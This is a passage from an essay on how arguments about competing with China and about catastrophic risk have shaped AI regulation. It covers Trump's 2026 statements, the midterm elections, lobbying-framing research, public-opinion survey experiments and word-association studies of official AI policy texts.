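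Trump answered two days later in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and the campaign against AI and data centres a conspiracy, and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put AI risk in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russian interference.

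This went beyond the competitiveness frame, which lets someone admit that AI is dangerous and still argue that losing to China would be worse. Trump denied the danger, which undermined the third premise of the China argument. If nobody can lose control of AI, there is no reason to trust Americans more than anyone else to keep control of it. The remaining argument is about power and money, which may still persuade many people but gives those who fear catastrophe no reason to accept preemption.

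The Trump administration still accepted safety measures, at its own discretion, as a defence against hackers and foreign governments. In June it had arranged voluntary tests for hacking abilities and forced Fable 5 off the market, and in the September posts Trump boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. He rejected the idea that AI itself might escape control, and that companies should therefore have permanent legal duties.

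Congress did not act before the elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly weak one on the electricity costs AI imposes on consumers. Legislators apparently thought voters cared more about their electricity bills than about the risk of human extinction from AI.

In November the Democrats won both chambers. ABC News reported that AI had become a political liability by September, and Trump had accused Democrats of stoking the panic. But the election result is poor evidence of what voters think about catastrophic risk or the race with China. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and people who were angry about data centres, jobs or chatbots for children could all have voted the same way.

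The election result matters more for what Congress can pass. Many Democrats had refused to give up state laws even in exchange for audits, so a moratorium on those laws without federal duties has little chance in the new Congress. A strong federal safety law would still have to get past Trump's veto. Bills that do not pass by early January lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027, just before the new members take their seats.

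## Lobbying studies and survey experiments on whether framing works

The Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws shows how hard it is to judge a frame from a single case, because the vote can't be repeated with different arguments. The arguments about children and musicians may have persuaded senators more than the argument about China, or the opponents might have won whatever they said.

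A group's interests also tend to shape how it frames an issue, whether or not it has a strategy. A carmaker, for example, talks about the cost of a rule, while an environmental group talks about the climate. In AI policy, people with different motives often use the same argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes some people who sincerely believe in a race with China and others who want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns.

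Researchers can get around this by comparing dozens of laws, so that similar groups win on some and lose on others, or by running survey experiments that randomly assign people to read different arguments. Comparing laws captures real decisions, but researchers can't control who makes which argument. Survey experiments give them that control, but the participants are usually members of the public who don't make policy.

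### Measuring whether officials moved towards a frame

Klüver and Mahoney (2015), in *Measuring interest group framing strategies in public policy debates*, proposed a way to find frames in the papers lobbyists send to the European Commission, and tried it on two EU debates about the environment and transport. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2010), in *Framing Policy Debates in the European Union*, had described a procedure of this kind in a funding proposal:

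1. Researchers collect the lobbyists' papers, along with the Commission's texts from before and after the consultation. They remove names and words such as "the".
2. A program records which words occur in which document, and groups documents with similar vocabulary. The researchers look at each group's typical words and interpret them as a frame.
3. The program places the documents and groups on a map, where a short distance means similar vocabulary.
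4. The researchers measure how far the Commission's earlier and later texts are from each group. If the distance has shrunk, they count the group as successful.

In an invented example, the Commission plans to require testing of AI models and receives four replies. Researchers count how many words per 1,000 in the replies are about cost ("burden", "delay") and how many are about danger ("harm", "accident").

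| Document | Cost words | Danger words |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up association | 11 | 1 |
| Software company | 9 | 3 |
| Consumer group | 2 | 13 |
| Safety institute | 0 | 15 |
| Commission, first text | 4 | 10 |
| Commission, later text | 7 | 6 |

The two business papers form a group with an average of 10 cost words and 2 danger words. The other two average 1 and 14. The distance between two points is

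√(difference in cost words² + difference in danger words²)

The Commission's first text is √(6² + 8²) = 10 from the business group, and its later text is √(3² + 4²) = 5 from that group. The Commission's distance from the other group grows from 5 to 10, so business won on this measure. A real program uses the whole vocabulary and finds the groups itself instead of starting from two lists of words.

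Mahoney and Baumgartner tried the procedure on the Commission's 2007 plan to cut carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. The program sorted the papers of 23 interest groups into three frames, about advertising, the car industry and the environment. Between February and December, the Commission's distance from the industry frame fell from 0.81 to 0.68, while its distance from the environmental frame rose from 0.14 to 0.26. The Commission had moved towards the industry frame but was still much closer to the environmental one.

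This doesn't show that the carmakers' arguments caused the move, and Mahoney and Baumgartner themselves consider it impossible to identify influence in this way. The Commission's earlier text was a policy paper and the later one a draft regulation, so some of the movement may just reflect legal drafting. A study of the EU's delay to its high-risk AI rules would have the same problem, because the Commission's language would have moved towards that of business whether officials were worried about competitiveness or were only waiting for technical standards.

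The program also grouped some organizations oddly. It put Friends of the Earth with the publishers, and an association of carmakers with the environmentalists. It also put producers of biodiesel and natural gas in the environmental frame, since they wrote about global warming because it made their fuels look better. That last grouping is arguably correct, because the producers did use the frame, and it shows that groups can use the same frame for different reasons.

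### Which arguments lobbyists choose, and which ones officials share

Lobbyists may tailor their arguments to the government department that leads on AI. *Framing in context* (Klüver, Mahoney and Opper, 2015) tested the hypothesis that lobbyists tailor their frames to the European Commission department drafting the law, using data on more than 3,000 interest groups in 44 EU policy debates.

Lobbying groups were much more likely to stress public goods, such as the environment or human rights, when a department like environment or justice was in charge. But the researchers found no systematic link between the type of department and the use of economic frames. If this holds for AI, putting a justice department in charge would bring in more arguments about rights but no fewer about growth.

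Trade associations and similar groups used economic frames considerably more often than campaign groups did, but individual companies did not differ significantly from campaign groups. Counting mentions of competitiveness will therefore miss some commercial lobbying. Google, for example, used a security argument against compulsory disclosure in its 2025 submission to the White House.

Boräng and Naurin (2015) looked at the officials as well. They used 144 interviews with lobbyists and Commission officials about 55 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 to check whether the two groups saw the same thing at stake in a proposal. Business did not dominate officials' thinking in every case. At one level of media coverage, the predicted chance that an official's view matched the lobbyist's was 46 percent for civil society groups and 13 percent for business.

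Boräng and Naurin argue that business frames do better as publicity increases, because business dominates media coverage of EU proposals. These frames do worse when many affected interests take part, because a narrow, self-regarding frame is hard to promote in front of a large audience. The EU AI Act attracted wide participation and a lot of publicity, so these effects would have worked against each other.

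Competitiveness arguments may also help companies avoid the disadvantage of appearing self-interested. A company that asks for relief because compliance is expensive is obviously speaking for itself, but it can request the same relief on Europe's behalf by arguing that Europe needs AI champions. As European companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha could make that argument in 2023 in a way that OpenAI could not.

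A lobbyist's position may match an official's because the two already agreed before they met. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall argue in *Information or Context* that lobbyists get closer to the Commission's position by supplying useful information, especially if they belong to the same policy community as the officials. In AI policy, this is a serious alternative to framing as an explanation, because the developers of the most capable models know things about them that officials cannot easily learn elsewhere, and the drafters of the EU code of practice needed that knowledge.

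### Frames shared by a whole coalition

The best evidence that frames affect outcomes concerns coalitions. Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing and lobbying success*, studied more than 600 companies, campaign groups, trade unions and other organisations lobbying on 50 issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They used newspaper articles to record which priorities each organisation stressed, such as safety, the economy or rights, and then examined which organisations got the policy they wanted.

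The frame used by an organisation's whole camp affected its success, but the organisation's own frame made no significant difference. A member of the most united camp had a predicted 65 percent chance of success, compared with 26 percent for a member of the least united one. The predicted chance also rose from 41 to 63 percent if the camp's main frame came to dominate the debate.

These differences are large, though the first compares the two extremes. They are also correlations. Members of a camp may make the same arguments because their case is simple or popular, which would help them win anyway, and journalists may give more space to the side that seems to be winning.

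The moratorium's opponents won easily even though they used more varied arguments than its supporters, which goes against the pattern. They needed votes from Republicans with different concerns, and a range of arguments may suit that task better than one. Similarly, Mahoney and Baumgartner suggest that policymakers may trust a frame more if very different groups use it. A single vote does not refute a finding from 50 issues, but it is a reason not to assume that the side with more unified arguments always wins.

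Changing the subject of a debate is much harder than doing well within it. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found that fewer than five percent were significantly reframed. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007) add that politics would have little structure if individual lobbyists could redirect attention as they pleased. It is therefore unlikely that one company, however well it phrased its arguments, caused the talk of competitiveness that spread through AI policy in 2025.

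### Experiments with race and extinction messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran an early experiment on messages about an AI race, surveying 2,000 American adults in 2018. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the wording of the messages. Everyone first read that leading analysts say an AI arms race between the United States and China is beginning. One group then read a short news article saying that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quote from a senior national security official. A second group read that the race could lead to catastrophe, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read no article.

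On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the country should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race. Many saw no contradiction between the two. Respondents who had read about these dangers agreed more with cooperation than with investment.

The experiment only compares different reactions to a race. It can't isolate the effect of the race frame itself, because even the control group had just read that a race was beginning. It also included no questions about safety duties for American developers, which became the main dispute several years later.

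Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen within ten years, or how significant it would be.

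The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
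| Immediate harms would be significant | 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in the first study they increased worry about these harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

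The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for crowding out. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some effects will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in the third study, which was large enough that its result makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence against crowding out in people's minds, at least immediately after they read a few headlines.

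The survey experiments provide less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to official agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A voter can worry about two things at once, but the drafters of a code have a deadline and can list only so many risks. The drafters of the EU code removed discrimination from their compulsory list.

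Campaigners have asked whether warnings of extinction get anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They support this with a message test on 1,063 people. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns, so they had a practical stake in the answer. Their advice also has a drawback for anyone worried about loss of control, because people who join a campaign over chatbots and mental health may demand protection for children and have no particular interest in whether a developer tests its model for deception.

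### What people say about safety, speed and China

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on AI rules, a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents were shown pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and were asked to choose between the two in each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

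People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 percent of the time and proposals that put innovation first roughly 44 percent of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Left-right ideology made no difference, but people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety.

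So the public leans towards safety, but not overwhelmingly. Proposals that favoured innovation still won more than 40% of the time, and people rated them above the middle of the scale on average. The experiment also did not test catastrophic or alignment risk separately, so someone who wanted safe policing might have been thinking of wrongful arrests.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention a rival country, but a survey reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) did. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters to weigh stricter regulation against possibly losing America's lead to China. A majority still preferred stricter regulation.

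Other polls seem to suggest the opposite. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of Americans think it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public's view broadly matches the White House's framing of a race for dominance.

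| Survey | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | Majority saw it as crucial |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of US leadership, in words | 43 percent said extremely or very important |
| Swartz | Stricter regulation or keeping the lead over China | Majority chose regulation |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Proposals with several features, including safety or innovation | Safety ahead by 12 points |

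The results are compatible, because people can want their country to lead and still rank safety higher when they have to choose. Respondents to the RAND and Pew surveys could approve of leadership without giving anything up. Politicians can accurately quote those surveys to argue for looser rules, or Change Research to argue for tighter ones.

RAND and Pew also show how much the answer scale matters. People who would hesitate to call leadership "very important" may still rate it seven out of ten, and the size of the majority then depends on which scores the researchers count as crucial.

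A question can also rest on a premise that respondents do not believe. Change Research described America's lead in AI as something the country might lose. But in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead in AI as to say the United States was, and many were unsure. Someone who thinks the lead is already gone has little to lose by choosing stricter rules, so the responses may overstate how much of a lead people would knowingly give up.

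None of these surveys measures the effect of the China argument. To measure it, researchers would have to ask everyone about the same safety duty but mention China to a randomly chosen half. Change Research presented the trade-off to voters directly and found that a majority still supported stricter rules, but this result does not show how many voters the argument dissuaded.

### What official texts mean by "safety" and "risk"

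Governments that use the same words may mean different things by them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which words appeared in it together. They then scored each pair of words:

score = log[p(a,b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a,b)

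Here p(a) is the share of windows that contain word a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both a and b. A score of 0 means the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart.

The word closest to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). The Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things, with the EU certifying a product, the United States trying to make a system reliable, and China protecting social order.

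The European result fits the history of the AI Act, which the Commission modelled on product safety law. The American result is much weaker than it looks. In Guo and Zhang's data, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, and a 15-word window that moves one word at a time counts each occurrence of a word 15 times. "Robustness" therefore seems to have occurred only once in the American texts after processing, close to the word "safety". The same seems true of "reliability", which ranked second. The scoring method favours rare words that happen to appear near "safety". "Health", by contrast, appeared in 975 of the European windows.

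The choice of texts matters at least as much. Guo and Zhang's American texts include President Biden's revoked order on AI. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) instead compared the AI Act with four of Trump's 2025 orders. It found that words such as "compliance", "provider" and "conformity" were prominent in the European law, and "national", "promote" and "leadership" in the American orders. Nizza reads this as evidence of two ways of thinking about regulation.

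Some of the difference comes from the kind of document. A law that places duties on companies will often mention providers and compliance, while an order to federal officials will mention agencies and policy. One of the four orders was about permits for data centres and another was about exports. California's SB 53, which places duties on developers, would be a fairer comparison with the AI Act and would probably show a smaller difference between the US and the EU.

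Word counts are especially poor at measuring attention to catastrophic and alignment risks. "High-risk" was the best-connected term in Guo and Zhang's European network, but in the AI Act it is a legal label for uses such as hiring tools, so new rules on recruitment software would raise a count of "risk". A search for "alignment" would miss SB 1047, which covered the problem without naming it, but would find the AI Act, which mentions the term in a non-binding recital.

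Word counts can be useful when a word is missing. For example, "safe" barely appears in Trump's January 2025 order, which is some evidence of his priorities. But a researcher has to read the text to tell whether officials left a topic out or just called it something else.

Boräng, Eising and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying frames*, compared automatic word analysis with hand coding and interviews, using one EU environmental debate. For alignment risk, hand coding is the most promising of the three. A coder can check whether each legal duty requires anyone to look for behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended, and what happens if they find it. That takes longer than counting words, but there are few enough laws on advanced AI to make it practical.

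### From voters and ordinary laws to officials deciding on AI

Participants in most survey experiments read an argument once and respond immediately, whereas officials hear the arguments for and against a rule for months from people paid to make them. Mahoney and Baumgartner note that specialists already understand the points they disagree with, so it is hard to surprise them with a new one. A few headlines are therefore likely to have less effect on officials who know the subject than on the public. However, catastrophic AI risk was new to many officials in 2023, so early arguments about it may have influenced them more than arguments about a familiar issue such as car emissions would have.

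Officials also face political risks that survey respondents do not when they put safety ahead of beating China. A governor who signs a strict law, for example, may have to explain why a company moved its headquarters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Many officials fit that description, so they may favour safety somewhat less than the public does, although the survey did not sample officials as such.

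The research on the European Commission studies actual policymakers, but mostly on issues where the harm was easier to establish. Participants in the debate on car emissions could measure carbon dioxide in grams per kilometre, whereas there is no agreed measure of how likely an AI model is to escape its developer's control, and a few companies hold much of the evidence. Lobbyists' information and their access to the officials who need it are therefore likely to matter more in AI than in most of the issues these researchers studied.

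These studies of the Commission also cover how it drafts proposals, but the most important changes to the EU's rules on AI models came later, in negotiations between Parliament and national governments. In the United States, some decisions, such as Newsom's veto and Trump's executive orders, depended on one person. For such decisions, a coalition that repeats the same message in the newspapers may matter less than one well-placed adviser.

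Junk and Rasmussen's finding that a lobbyist's own frame rarely matters probably applies to AI too, because officials in any policy area hear from too many people for one organisation's wording to stand out. A phrase that appears in a company's letter and later in a law is therefore weak evidence of that company's influence, unless others on its side were using it too.

Researchers could test this more directly by sending legislative staff the same draft duty, such as testing for loss of control before release, with different cover notes. Some staff would get a note about China, and others a note about hackers or customers' trust. Researchers could then ask whether it is proper for government to require the duty. The answers would be first reactions, but they would come from people who help decide which duties end up in legislation.
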